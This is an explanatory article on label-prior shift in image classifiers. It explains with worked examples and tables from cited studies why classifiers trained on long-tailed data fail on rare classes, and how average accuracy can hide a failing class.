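# Label-prior shift and worst-class accuracy in image classifiers

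## What is label-prior shift, and how does it differ from a long-tailed training set?

An image classifier is a program that gives each picture one label from a fixed list, such as a species or a diagnosis. It learns from labelled pictures. Label-prior shift means that the mix of classes in use differs from the mix in training, while the kind of pictures within each class stays the same. It is also called label shift or prior shift, and medical papers usually call it prevalence shift. Most classifiers do better on some classes than on others, so a change in the mix can change the share of correct answers even if the classifier stays the same.

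A two-class medical example shows the effect. *Deep learning-based identification of aberrant anterior tibial artery on knee MRI*, a Brazilian multicentre study, trained a network to recognise an unusual course of one of the leg's arteries. The development data were deliberately enriched so that 37.7% of the scans showed the variant. The test set was chosen to resemble ordinary practice, and only 37 of its 617 examinations (6.0%) showed it. Sensitivity (the share of variant knees that the network caught) stayed high and specificity (the share of normal knees that it passed as normal) held steady, but precision (the share of flagged knees that really had the variant) fell.

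Suppose, for illustration, that the network correctly classifies 90% of variant knees and 90% of normal ones. If 37.7% of knees are variants, about 84% of its variant predictions are correct. If 6.0% are variants, only about 36% are correct, because there are far more normal knees to misclassify for each variant.

### The definition and its assumption

We write $x$ for an image and $y$ for its class. The class prior $p(y)$ is the share of images that belong to each class in a given setting. For example, the prior of the artery variant was 0.377 in development and 0.060 in the outside test. Per-class accuracy, or recall, is the share of class $i$'s images that the classifier labels correctly, written $\mathrm{Acc}_i$. With two classes, sensitivity and specificity are the two per-class accuracies.

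Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020), in *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, define label shift by two conditions:

$$p_{\text{test}}(x\mid y)=p_{\text{train}}(x\mid y),\qquad p_{\text{test}}(y)\neq p_{\text{train}}(y).$$

The first condition is the key assumption. It requires images of class $i$ to have the same distribution in the new setting as in the old. Šipka, Šulc and Matas, in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, offer species identification as a natural fit, because a plant looks the same wherever it grows, but how often people encounter it depends on the place and the time of year. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software for detecting early cancer in the gullet, lists season and biased sample selection as common causes of changed prevalence. Biased selection is roughly what the knee researchers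 introduced on purpose.

### Accuracy as a weighted sum

Take a classifier $h$ that no longer changes, and let it meet images whose class prior is $g=(g_1,\dots,g_m)$. Split the event "the answer is correct" according to the true class:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(g)=P(h(x)=y)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}P(y=i)\,P(h(x)=i\mid y=i)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} g_i\,\mathrm{Acc}_i .$$

This is the law of total probability, which holds for any data. Label-prior shift adds the assumption that the classifier and the distribution of images within each class stay the same. $\mathrm{Acc}_i$ depends only on those two things, so the per-class accuracies measured in the old setting carry over to the new one, and only the weights $g_i$ change.

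Suppose the knee network caught 60% of the variants and correctly classified 95% of the normal knees (again, invented figures). Its overall accuracy is $0.377\times0.60+0.623\times0.95$, or 81.8%, on the enriched mix and $0.060\times0.60+0.940\times0.95$, or 92.9%, on the ordinary mix. Accuracy rises by eleven points even though the network still misses two variants in five. If the same network moved the other way, from a setting where the variant is rare to a specialist clinic where it is common, its accuracy would fall by eleven points.

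Because the sum is linear, the size of any such change is easy to work out. Moving a tenth of all images from a class with 90% accuracy to a class with 20% lowers overall accuracy by seven points. A classifier with equal accuracy on every class would keep the same overall accuracy under any label-prior shift, but real classifiers' accuracy varies widely between classes. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2020 that a ResNet-50, then a standard image network, had an average error of about 24% on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, and an error of about 80% on certain classes. If one of those classes made up an extra tenth of the images, with the rest in their old proportions, overall error would rise from 24% to nearly 30%.

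The same reasoning applies to the kinds of mistake a classifier makes. Šipka and colleagues point out that the whole confusion matrix (the table of how often images of each class receive each label) does not change under prior shift. Precision does change, as in the knee study, because it combines entries of that table in proportions that depend on the prior.

Label-prior shift can change the best answer to an ambiguous image. If several diseases share a symptom and one of them breaks out, the sensible diagnosis changes even though the symptom looks the same. A classifier that still assumes the old class frequencies will then be less accurate than it could be.

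### When the pictures change too

Other kinds of shift violate the assumption. Šipka and colleagues describe covariate shift, where the distribution of images $p(x)$ changes but not the probability of each class given the image, and conditional shift, where $p(x\mid y)$ changes but the priors don't. A new scanner that produces noisier images of every knee would cause conditional shift. The weighted sum still holds after such a change, but it no longer helps with prediction because the old values of $\mathrm{Acc}_i$ may be wrong for the new images.

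A subtler case arises when the mix changes inside a class. Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts*, treat this separately as a group-level shift, where a group is a class combined with some attribute, such as waterbirds photographed against water. If $a$ is the attribute, then

$$\mathrm{Acc}_i=\sum_a p(a\mid y=i)\,\mathrm{Acc}_{i,a}.$$

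If a classifier recognises 95% of waterbirds on water and 60% of waterbirds on land, its accuracy for the class is about 93% when 95 in every 100 waterbirds are on water, but 77.5% when half are on land. This drop can happen without any change in the share of waterbirds among all images, so tracking class priors alone would not reveal it. In principle, the weighted sum can be applied to groups within each class instead, but someone must know the relevant attribute and label it.

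Real changes of setting tend to involve several kinds of shift at once. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) includes a test on retinal photographs in which the scanner, the patient population and the prevalence of each disease grade all differ between the training source and the test sources. In its test on everyday objects, the images change from photographs to clip art, paintings and sketches, and the class mix changes too. According to *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a change in prevalence alters predictive values such as precision, whereas a change in equipment or population can also affect how well a model ranks cases and how closely its confidence matches its accuracy.

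Pure label-prior shift is an idealisation, and how well it approximates a real shift has to be checked case by case. In the knee study, the outside patients also had more accompanying illnesses than the development patients. Specificity was steady and sensitivity was high, which is some evidence that the class mix mattered most. That evidence is rather coarse, because with 37 variant knees each miss lowers sensitivity by 2.7 points.

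### Where the long tail comes in

A long-tailed training set is a single dataset in which a few head classes have most of the images and many tail classes have few, whereas label-prior shift is a difference in class proportions between two settings, such as training and use. Either can occur without the other. If a classifier is trained on the birds of one region in their natural proportions and used in the same region, the training set is long-tailed but there is no shift. If it is instead trained on equal numbers of each species, there is a shift even though the training set has no tail. *DirPA* (2026) concerns this second case in recognising crop types from a handful of examples, where training usually presents the classes in equal numbers but the crops actually grown are long-tailed.

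Most research papers study a long-tailed training set paired with a balanced test set. *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2019) assumes that $p(x\mid y)$ is the same in both and that the test distribution picks a class uniformly and then an image from that class. It describes this as a label-shift problem in which the new prior is known. Wei and colleagues likewise call it a special case of class-prior shift. In the weighted sum, $g_i$ changes from the training share of class $i$ to $1/m$ for every class.

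Two separate problems combine when a classifier trained on a long-tailed set is tested on a balanced one. The tail classes make up a larger share of the test set, which is the label-prior shift. They also tend to have low per-class accuracy because the training set has few images of them. This would be true without the shift, but it would barely affect the overall score.

Few real settings have a uniform class mix. Cao and colleagues justify choosing a uniform prior by citing concerns such as fairness and transfer to new domains. The prior is probably better read as a decision to count every class equally than as a forecast of the class mix.

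### What a practitioner may know about the future mix

Zhang and colleagues sort the work on label shift by how much anyone knows about the new prior.

Sometimes the practitioner knows the label prior at deployment, or is willing to fix it in advance. It may come from existing records: *DirPA* describes earlier work that took the prior from crop statistics. A team can also estimate it from new data. *Optimization of a mobile imaging system to aid in evaluating patients* did this for a tool to decide which dental patients need a specialist's opinion on a mouth lesion, gathering data from the kind of clinic where the tool was meant to be used. In the representative test set, 97% of cases needed no referral, whereas the earlier training data had come partly from a high-prevalence group. Assuming a uniform prior, as the long-tail benchmarks do, is another way of fixing it in advance.

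In other cases the new prior is unknown, but unlabelled images from the new setting are available. Since the confusion matrix stays fixed under pure label-prior shift, one can estimate the new prior from the proportions of the classifier's predicted labels, without labelling any images. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) both address this problem. The estimate relies on the assumption that $p(x\mid y)$ has not changed. If the new camera has also changed the images, that change may appear in the estimate as a change in class proportions.

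Sometimes a team has neither a figure for the test prior nor a sample from which to estimate it. The classifier may be deployed in many places at once, or the class mix may keep changing. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a vehicle-detection camera on a car that drives across a city. The team can then only guard against a bad prior. In the extreme case, every image belongs to the classifier's weakest class, and overall accuracy equals the accuracy of that class. Zhang and colleagues consider this too pessimistic for many purposes, so they train against the worst prior within a chosen distance of the training prior. Cao and colleagues, who assume a known test prior, object that the learning problem is very hard when only a bound on the shift is known. Both points seem fair. The less a team knows about the test prior, the more accuracy on the likely mix it may have to give up to guard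 against other mixes, so it is worth learning as much about the prior as possible.

### How the standard benchmarks are made

Much of the evidence on long-tailed training comes from datasets that researchers made long-tailed on purpose. They usually measure imbalance with the imbalance ratio $\rho$, the number of training images in the largest class divided by the number in the smallest. For the original ImageNet, $\rho$ is only 1.78. Researchers make a long-tailed version by removing most of the training images from most classes and keeping the test set balanced.

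Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, made a long-tailed training set from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, with 500 training images in each. They number the classes from 0 and keep $500\,\mu^i$ images of class $i$. For the largest class to have 100 times as many images as the smallest, $\mu^{99}$ must be $1/100$, so $\mu$ is about 0.955. Class 0 then keeps all 500 of its images, class 99 keeps 5, and half of the classes keep fewer than 50. Du and Wu (2023), in *No One Left Behind*, report a total of 10,847 images. The largest class makes up 4.6% of this training set and the smallest about 0.05%, while every class makes up exactly 1% of the test set.

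In *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-LT and Places-LT (Places is a collection of scene photographs). They set the class sizes by a Pareto distribution, a standard form for long tails, with power value 6, and picked the images within each class at random. For Places-LT, they took the class ranking from another, already imbalanced version of Places, so its head classes are the ones that had more pictures in that version.

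| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Largest and smallest class | Imbalance ratio | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT | 100 | 10,847 | 500 and 5 | 100 | 10,000 |
| ImageNet-LT | 1,000 | 115,846 | 1,280 and 5 | 256 | 50,000 |
| Places-LT | 365 | 62,500 | 4,980 and 5 | 996 | 36,500 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 8,142 | 437,513 | 1,000 and 2 | 500 | about 24,000 |

(Anyone who goes back to Liu and colleagues will find 184,500 images given for Places-LT. *To Balance or Not to Balance* (2019) breaks the dataset down into 62,500 training, 7,300 validation and 36,500 test images, and Du and Wu use the same training and test figures.)

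These benchmarks are still in regular use; *LIFT+* (2025), a method for adapting large pretrained models, reports results on all four. They are useful here because the images removed from a class are chosen at random. Removing them changes how many images the class has but not what they look like, so $p(x\mid y)$ stays fixed by construction, apart from any differences that already existed between the original training and test images.

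The imbalance ratio deserves some caution because it depends only on the sizes of the largest and smallest classes. Šipka and colleagues set aside 50 images per class of CIFAR-100 for validation before making the training set long-tailed. Their largest class had 450 images and their smallest had 4, a ratio of 112.5. One more image in the smallest class would have lowered the ratio to 90.

iNaturalist is long-tailed without artificial subsampling, because its pictures come from a website where amateur naturalists post what they have seen, and some species are more common or easier to photograph. *The iNaturalist Species Classification and Detection Dataset* (Van Horn, Mac Aodha and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2017 edition, which has 579,184 training images of 5,089 classes and a ratio of 435 between the largest and smallest classes. The top 1% of classes hold over 16% of the training images.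 For each species, Van Horn and colleagues ranked the photographers by number of observations, put the 40% with the fewest into the test split and left the others for training and validation. This stops a network from scoring well by recognising a photographer's camera or back garden. But because the test pictures come from different photographers with fewer observations, $p(x\mid y)$ may differ between the training and test sets.

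The 2018 edition has a balanced test set but only three test images per species, so accuracy on each species can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. Du and Wu, who study the worst classes, left this edition out of their experiments for that reason.

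## Why do classifiers trained on skewed data fail on rare classes?

In *OFBD*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-32, a small image network, on the version of CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance ratio of 100. They used standard training, which minimises the average loss over all training images. On the balanced test set, the network correctly classified 65% of images from classes with more than 100 training images, 37% from classes with 20 to 100, and only 9% from classes with fewer than 20.

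Classifiers trained on skewed data may fail on rare classes for several reasons. When an image is ambiguous, guessing the common class is right more often. A handful of images may not show enough of what a class looks like. Training may give small classes poor weights or tie them to the wrong features. Some classes are hard to recognise however many images they have. These explanations can all be true at once, but they predict different results. Changing how the network makes its final choice between classes should improve accuracy on rare classes if that choice is at fault, but not if the training set had too few images of them.

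### The most accurate rule can neglect a rare class

Suppose a single number $x$ summarises each image. It follows a normal distribution with variance 1 in both classes, with mean −1 in the common class and +1 in the rare class. The common class makes up 99% of images and the rare class 1%. The classifier's designer knows these distributions and proportions exactly, so does not need to estimate them from data.

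The most accurate rule gives each $x$ the label with the higher probability. By Bayes' rule, it should answer "rare" when

$$0.01\,e^{-(x-1)^2/2}>0.99\,e^{-(x+1)^2/2}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $2x>\ln 99$, or $x>2.30$. That threshold is 1.3 standard deviations above the rare class's mean, so the rule correctly classifies only 9.7% of rare images, compared with 99.95% of common ones. Its overall accuracy is about 99.0%.

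In 10,000 images, 100 of them rare, this rule makes about 95 errors, and 90 of those are rare images. A threshold of 0, halfway between the two means, would miss only 16 rare images but would mislabel about 1,570 common ones. Anyone who counts every error equally should prefer the rule that misses nine rare images in ten. (It barely beats a program that always answers "common", which makes 100 errors.)

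The same rule does badly when the mix changes:

| Share of the rare class in use | Accuracy with threshold 2.30 | Accuracy with threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.0% | 84.1% |
| 50% | 54.8% | 84.1% |
| 99% | 10.6% | 84.1% |

Standard training has much the same target. Zhang and colleagues write the average training loss as an average of the per-class losses, weighted by each class's share of the training set, so a class with 1% of the images gets 1% of the weight. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability for the correct class. A network that minimises it well enough will output the class probabilities that hold under the training mix. Picking the most probable class then gives the rule above, and adding more images in the same proportions would not change its threshold.

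The loss of accuracy on rare classes depends heavily on how much the classes overlap, because the prior only matters for images that could plausibly belong to either class. With means of −2 and +2 and the same 99:1 mix, the best rule correctly classifies 80% of rare images. This rises to 98.7% with means of −3 and +3.

If this were the whole problem, the trained network would still contain what it needs to recognise rare classes, and moving the threshold would be enough. (Logit adjustment does this by adding an offset to each class's score.) An experiment on bird photographs gives some idea of how much of the failure the threshold explains. In *The Devil is in the Tails*, Van Horn and Perona (2017) took 1,000 species from eBird, a website for recording bird sightings, and used 100 as head classes and 900 as tail classes. They trained Inception-v3, then a standard network, starting from a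 version pretrained on ImageNet, and tested it on 30 images of every species. They then remeasured accuracy on the tail images, ignoring the scores of all head species.

| Training images per head species | Training images per tail species | Tail accuracy, any answer allowed | Tail accuracy, head answers barred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 34.0% | 35.0% |
| 100 | 10 | 34.5% | 40.5% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 38.6% | 50.9% |
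| 100 | 100 | 72.2% | 73.2% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 71.5% | 75.3% |

When the training set has 1,000 images per head species and 10 per tail species, preventing the network from choosing head species raises tail accuracy by 12 points. Having fewer options makes any task easier, but the first row, where the classes are balanced, suggests that this accounts for only about one point. The rest comes from images where the network ranked the correct species above all other tail species but below a head species.

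The table also shows that extra images of head species taught the network features that help with tail species, but most of the benefit disappeared in the final choice, as Van Horn and Perona acknowledge in their supplementary material. Their conclusion that extra head images do next to nothing for the tail is roughly true of the ordinary scores, which rise from 34.0% to 38.6% as the head species go from 10 to 1,000 images. With head answers barred, however, the scores rise from 35.0% to 50.9%. Barring head answers can diagnose the problem but can't fix it, because it requires knowing in advance that the bird belongs to a tail species.

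### Too few images to learn from

Even when the network was not allowed to answer with a head class, it classified only 50.9% of tail images correctly. Increasing the number of training images per tail species from 10 to 100 raised that accuracy to 75.3% under the same restriction. In this experiment, the shortage of images lowered tail accuracy about twice as much as competition from head classes did.

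A large network can fit nearly all of its training images, including the rare ones, so its training accuracy may be high for every class. But its accuracy on new images depends on how well the training images represent each class. The typical error of an average computed from $n$ random images is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so it is ten times as large for a class with 5 images as for a class with 500. The gap between training and test accuracy (the generalisation gap) therefore tends to be widest for the smallest classes.

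On the balanced bird datasets with 1,000 species, Van Horn and Perona got 33.2% accuracy with 10 images per species and 71.5% with 100. Showing the network the same few images more often did not make up for the lack of data. In the 1,000-versus-10 setting, tail accuracy was 33.5% when they filled the training batches with equal numbers of images from each species, compared with 38.6% when they sampled images in their natural proportions.

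On a long-tailed set of 550,692 images of 2,215 species, their classifier's average error across species was 48.6%. They estimate that the same number of images spread evenly, or about 249 per species, would give an error of about 27%. This estimate should be treated with some caution because they read it off the curve from their balanced datasets and did not train a network on such a set. An even spread would also remove both the shortage of tail images and the incentive to guess head species, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. But preventing the classifier from choosing head species on this dataset raised tail accuracy only from 49.7% to 53.4%, so most of the difference probably comes from the shortage.

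One might hope that a better algorithm could make up for the missing images by using the plentiful majority data. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2023), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, proved that there is a limit to this. They consider two classes, with $n_{\text{maj}}$ training examples of one and $n_{\text{min}}$ of the other, and a test set split evenly between them. Each example is a number between 0 and 1, and the density of each class can't change faster than $x$ does. The excess risk is the classifier's expected test error minus the error of the best possible rule. For any algorithm whatsoever, some pair of distributions gives

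$$\text{excess risk}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{600\,n_{\text{min}}^{1/3}}.$$

The number of majority examples does not appear in this bound. The right answer at each $x$ depends on which of the two densities is higher there. Even if we knew the majority density perfectly, only minority examples would give us information about the minority density.

Chatterji and colleagues then show that a crude method matches this rate. It discards majority examples at random until the classes are equal in size, divides the interval into roughly $n_{\text{min}}^{1/3}$ bins, and labels each bin by majority vote. Its excess risk is at most a constant times $1/n_{\text{min}}^{1/3}$, so halving the bound takes eight times as many minority examples. Because the rates match, no method can beat discarding majority data by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

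That exception could matter a lot in practice, because the theorem leaves a wide gap between the two constants. Its worst case also assumes nothing about the distributions except that they are smooth. Photographs have much more structure than that, and the bird experiment suggests that features learned from one species help with others. Published results that Chatterji and colleagues collected support this. With a tenfold imbalance, the best methods beat undersampling by 3.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.4 points on CIFAR-100.

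Their own experiment on real images still fits the theory fairly well. They started with 2,500 cat images and 500 dog images from CIFAR-10, set a fifth aside for validation, and weighted the loss so that both classes counted equally. Adding only dogs raised accuracy on a balanced test set by about 6 points. Adding only cats raised it little or not at all, and sometimes lowered it. Adding both in the original 5:1 ratio was less than 2 points better than adding the dogs alone. Since the weighted loss already removed the advantage of guessing "cat", the shortage of dog images more likely explains these results.

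### Gradients and weight vectors

Even on the training images, standard training treats large and small classes differently. The last layer of a typical network holds one weight vector $w_k$ for each class. The layers below turn image $i$ into a feature vector $h_i$, and the score of class $k$ is the product $w_k\cdot h_i$. The network converts the scores into probabilities $p_k(x_i)$. With cross-entropy loss, each step of gradient descent moves $w_k$ in the direction

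$$\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}\bigl(1-p_k(x_i)\bigr)h_i\;-\sum_{i:\,y_i\neq k}p_k(x_i)\,h_i .$$

Images of class $k$ pull its weight vector towards their features, and images of every other class push it away from theirs.

At the start of training on CIFAR-100-LT, the network gives each of the 100 classes a probability of about 1%. For the smallest class, which has 5 of the 10,847 images, the coefficients add up to about 5 for the pull from its own images and 108 for the push from all the others. For the largest class, which has 500 images, the pull is about 495 and the push about 103. In the balanced CIFAR-100, both sums are about 495 for every class.

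*Neural Collapse Inspired Attraction-Repulsion-Balanced Loss for Imbalanced Learning* (2022) attributes failure on rare classes to an imbalance between the parts of the gradient. Most of the gradient on each tail class's weight vector comes from the same head-class images, which would tend to drive the tail weight vectors in similar directions. Classes with similar weight vectors get similar scores on every image, so the network can hardly tell them apart.

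Fang, He and colleagues (2021) studied a simplified network in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*. They kept the last layer and replaced everything below it with feature vectors that the optimiser can choose freely, subject to a limit on their average squared length. With balanced classes, the best solution spreads the last layer's weight vectors as far apart as possible, at equal angles. With several equally large majority classes and several equally small minority classes, the minority classes' weight vectors move closer together as the imbalance ratio rises. Above a certain finite ratio they become identical, which Fang and colleagues call minority collapse.

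They then looked for it in a real network, VGG13, trained on parts of CIFAR-10 with seven majority classes of 5,000 images each and three smaller classes. The minority vectors did become parallel, at close to the predicted ratio. Even below that ratio, the angles between minority vectors were smaller than those between majority vectors.

Weight vectors can also differ in length, and a short one produces weak scores even if it points in the right direction. *Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) includes an extreme case, again with freely chosen features but with a squared-error loss. The four classes had 2,000, 495, 495 and 10 examples, and the smallest class's weight vector shrank to zero, to within $10^{-8}$, so its score would be zero for any image. This happened because the training objective penalizes large weights, and a longer vector would have added more to the penalty than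 it saved in average loss by fitting 10 examples out of 3,000.

This penalty, known as weight decay or regularisation, largely determines whether collapse happens. *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data* (2023) derives an exact threshold for a simplified model, which matches its experiments. If each minority class has $n_B$ of the $N$ training images, collapse begins when the regularisation strength exceeds $\sqrt{n_B}/N$. With $N$ fixed, cutting the minority classes to a quarter of their size halves the regularisation needed for collapse. *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Feature Model* (2024) extends the analysis to give a threshold for every class. It finds that even head classes can collapse when the dataset is very large or has very many classes, and it recommends weaker regularisation.

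Full collapse probably doesn't explain ordinary benchmark failures. *Imbalance Trouble* (2022) reports that collapse requires an imbalance ratio above 1,000 when weight decay is about 0.0005, or about 100 when weight decay is ten times stronger. With weak enough regularisation, it does not happen at any finite ratio. Chen and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0005 and a ratio of 100, and their network still reached only 9% accuracy on the smallest classes.

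The bird experiment is further evidence against full collapse. If the 900 tail species had shared one weight vector, excluding the head species as possible answers would have left the network with chance accuracy among the tail species, about 1 in 900. It was right half the time, at an imbalance ratio of 100. The angles between the weight vectors may still have narrowed somewhat, which could account for some of the remaining errors.

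### Backgrounds as a shortcut

Skewed data can distort the learned features as well as the weights. If all the training pictures of an Arctic fox show snow, snow predicts the label as well as the fox does, and may be easier to learn. Common classes usually appear against many backgrounds, so any single background is a poor clue to the label. Two papers from 2026 find signs that classifiers rely more on such shortcuts for rare classes.

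In *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one network on the full CIFAR-100 and another on its long-tailed version, then compared the two networks' class activation maps for the same images. These heat maps show the image regions that contribute most to a class's score. The maps agreed closely on head classes and much less on tail classes. In one example, the map for a speedboat shifts from the boat to the sea.

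A class with few training images might simply give noisier maps, so a difference from the balanced network's map doesn't prove that the network relies on the background. But Wan and colleagues also found that when the long-tailed network was given a tail image, its map for the most probable head class was closer to the balanced network's map than its map for the correct tail class was. This suggests that the long-tailed network can still locate the object, but that its score for the tail class draws on other parts of the image.

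Chen and colleagues measured the background more directly, using automatically generated masks to separate it from the object. They compared the average background features of each class in a long-tailed network with those in a balanced one. The difference was only slightly larger for classes with few images (0.86) than for classes with many (0.79). They also tracked the share of the gradient that fell on background regions during training. By their measure, this share rose by 0.4 for classes with many images and by 3.6 for classes with few.

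Chen and colleagues also edited the test images of ImageNet-LT. A network trained with balanced contrastive learning, an existing method for long-tailed data, classified 40% of images correctly when given only the object, 31% when the object was shown on a different background, and 20% when given only the background. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time, so the background carries a lot of information, although imperfect masks may have left traces of the object. The results aren't split by class size, so they can't show whether tail classes rely on backgrounds more than head classes do.

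Training that discouraged reliance on backgrounds, partly by pasting objects into other pictures, raised accuracy on the smallest classes from 9% to 24% and hardly changed accuracy on the largest. This is the best evidence that relying on backgrounds matters for accuracy. Some of the gain may come from the extra variety of the pasted images, since the method also improved accuracy by 1 to 2 points on balanced datasets. Classifiers rely on backgrounds partly because they have few images of a class. A hundred pictures of Arctic foxes, for example, would probably include some without snow.

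### Some classes are hard at any size

Rarity can't explain every failing class. The ResNet-50 that Zhang and colleagues examined misclassified about 80% of the images in some ImageNet classes, although the training set is nearly balanced. Its largest class has only 1.78 times as many images as its smallest. In the two-normal example, that ratio would lower the smaller class's accuracy from 84% to 76%, a drop far too small to explain an 80% error rate.

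Van Horn and Perona trained a classifier on 100 images of each of 1,000 bird species. The ten species they had picked as head classes for another experiment scored 55.7%, against 71.6% for the other 990. Since every species had the same number of images, these ten were harder for some other reason. With 10,000 training images each, they reached 94%, while the others, still at 100 images, stayed at about 71%, so the extra data more than made up for the difficulty. In a natural long-tailed dataset, a class's accuracy therefore reflects both its size and its difficulty, and a rare class may score higher than a common one if it is easier to recognize.

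Some difficulty would remain even with unlimited data, because some images could belong to more than one class. This difficulty is hard to measure in ordinary photographs, which don't come with the true probability of each class. Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, avoided this problem by building artificial datasets. For each class, they trained a normalising flow, a type of image generator that can also compute the exact probability density of any image. Bayes' rule then gives the exact probability of each class for each generated image.

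The best possible classifier would be wrong on 0.23% of images when sorting animal faces into three classes (cats, dogs and wild animals), and on 4.0% of images in a generated version of ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels. If photographs and generated images are similarly ambiguous, ambiguity explains only a small part of ResNet-50's average error of 24% on ImageNet, though the ambiguous images could be concentrated in a few classes.

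### Changing only the class mix

Khorasani and colleagues used the same generators to run a controlled test of label-prior shift. They kept the total at 5,000 images, a fifth of them for validation, and varied only the share of each animal class. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and tested it on 2,000 images from the balanced source.

| Class mix in training (%) | Accuracy on the balanced test set | Accuracy on validation images with the training mix |
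|---|---|---|
| Equal | 97.67% | 98.20% |
| 40 / 35 / 25 | 97.58% | 98.10% |
| 50 / 30 / 20 | 97.45% | 98.40% |
| 60 / 25 / 15 | 97.40% | 98.70% |
| 70 / 20 / 10 | 97.38% | 98.80% |

The strongest skew lowered accuracy on the balanced test by about 0.3 points, hardly more than the variation between repeated runs. Adding strong noise to the training images while keeping the classes equal in size lowered accuracy to 77% on average. Khorasani and colleagues conclude that class imbalance barely affects accuracy.

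That conclusion is too broad because the main ways in which rarity does harm were weak or absent in this experiment. The three classes are almost perfectly separable, so few images are ambiguous enough for the prior to change their predicted class, much as in the two-normal example with means of −3 and +3. The rarest class still had about 400 training images, 80 times as many as the smallest class in CIFAR-100-LT, and the network started with good features.

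Khorasani and colleagues report only average accuracy, but the average limits how badly any one class could have done. The test set has three equally common classes, so an overall error of 2.62% means the per-class errors add up to about 7.9 percentage points. Even if every mistake had fallen on the class that was rarest in training, its accuracy would have been about 92%. With 100 equally common classes, the same average error could mean that the classifier got every image in two classes wrong.

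## How does average accuracy hide a failing class, and which metrics show it?

Overall accuracy and balanced accuracy can both hide a failing class. Overall accuracy counts every image equally, so a class with 1% of the test images can change it by at most one point. Balanced accuracy, the plain mean of the per-class accuracies, counts every class equally, but with 1,000 classes, a class that falls from 100% to 0% lowers it by only 0.1 points.

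Take an invented classifier for five classes, A to E, which make up 50, 25, 15, 9 and 1% of the test images. Its per-class accuracies are 95, 90, 85, 80 and 5%. Its overall accuracy is

$$0.50\times95+0.25\times90+0.15\times85+0.09\times80+0.01\times5=90.0\%.$$

Class E contributes 0.05 points to overall accuracy. If the classifier recognised 80% of class E instead of 5%, overall accuracy would be 90.8%. Balanced accuracy would rise from 71.0% to 86.0%, a large change because there are only five classes. But a reader who sees only the 71.0% can't tell whether one class has failed or all five are mediocre.

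### Accuracy on a long-tailed test set

*Distilling Long-tailed Datasets* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested several methods of dataset distillation, which condenses a large training set into a few synthetic images per class. It used a version of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, whose test set was as long-tailed as its training set. The ten classes had 1,000, 555, 308, 170, 94, 52, 29, 16, 9 and 5 test images.

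With ten synthetic images per class, an earlier method called MTT produced a network that put every test image in the largest class. Its overall accuracy was 44.7%, because 1,000 of the 2,238 test images belong to that class. With 50 synthetic images per class, MTT's overall accuracy fell to 12.4%, although its balanced accuracy rose from 10% to 25%. Overall accuracy was therefore higher for the network that could not recognise nine of the ten classes.

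The two best methods in that test differed by half a point in overall accuracy (72.7% and 73.2%) and by 15 points in balanced accuracy (47% and 62%). Most of the gap in balanced accuracy came from classes with few test images. On the class with nine images, for example, one method got two right and the other got five.

### Rising averages, failing classes

Most long-tail benchmarks use a balanced test set, on which overall accuracy and balanced accuracy are the same number. This stops the head classes from dominating the score, but it doesn't stop the dilution of one class among many. Du and Wu compared five published methods on CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance ratio of 100:

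| Method | Main idea | Mean accuracy | Lowest per-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSCE | Offsets the scores by class size during training | 42.24% | 3% |
| DiVE | Learns from another network's outputs | 45.11% | 2% |
| MiSLAS | Trains the features and the last layer in separate stages | 47.05% | 5% |
| RIDE | Combines several expert networks | 48.64% | 2% |
| PaCo | Learns features by contrasting images | 51.24% | 5% |

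Mean accuracy rises by nine points down the table, while the lowest per-class accuracy stays between 2% and 5%. Each class has 100 test images, so the network got only two to five images of its worst class right. Random guessing would get about one. Du and Wu caution that the methods had different training settings, so the table is not a fair ranking. The table is still good evidence that the mean can improve a great deal without a clear change in the minimum.

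The same pattern appears with a different network. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Confusion-Aware Spectral Regularizer for Long-Tailed Recognition*, trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100-LT with eight earlier methods. Overall accuracy ranged from 42% to 51%, and worst-class accuracy from 0% to 8%. On the training images, the same networks got at least 80% of their worst class right, so the failure appears only on new images. The paper's own method, designed to improve worst-class accuracy, raised it to 14%, or 18% with extra data augmentation.

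Two methods can have nearly the same mean per-class accuracy but quite different minima. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) reports that on CIFAR-10-LT, standard training has a mean of 52% and a minimum of 26%, while logit adjustment has a mean of 51% and a minimum of 38%. Choosing by the mean would slightly favor standard training, even though its worst class is much less accurate.

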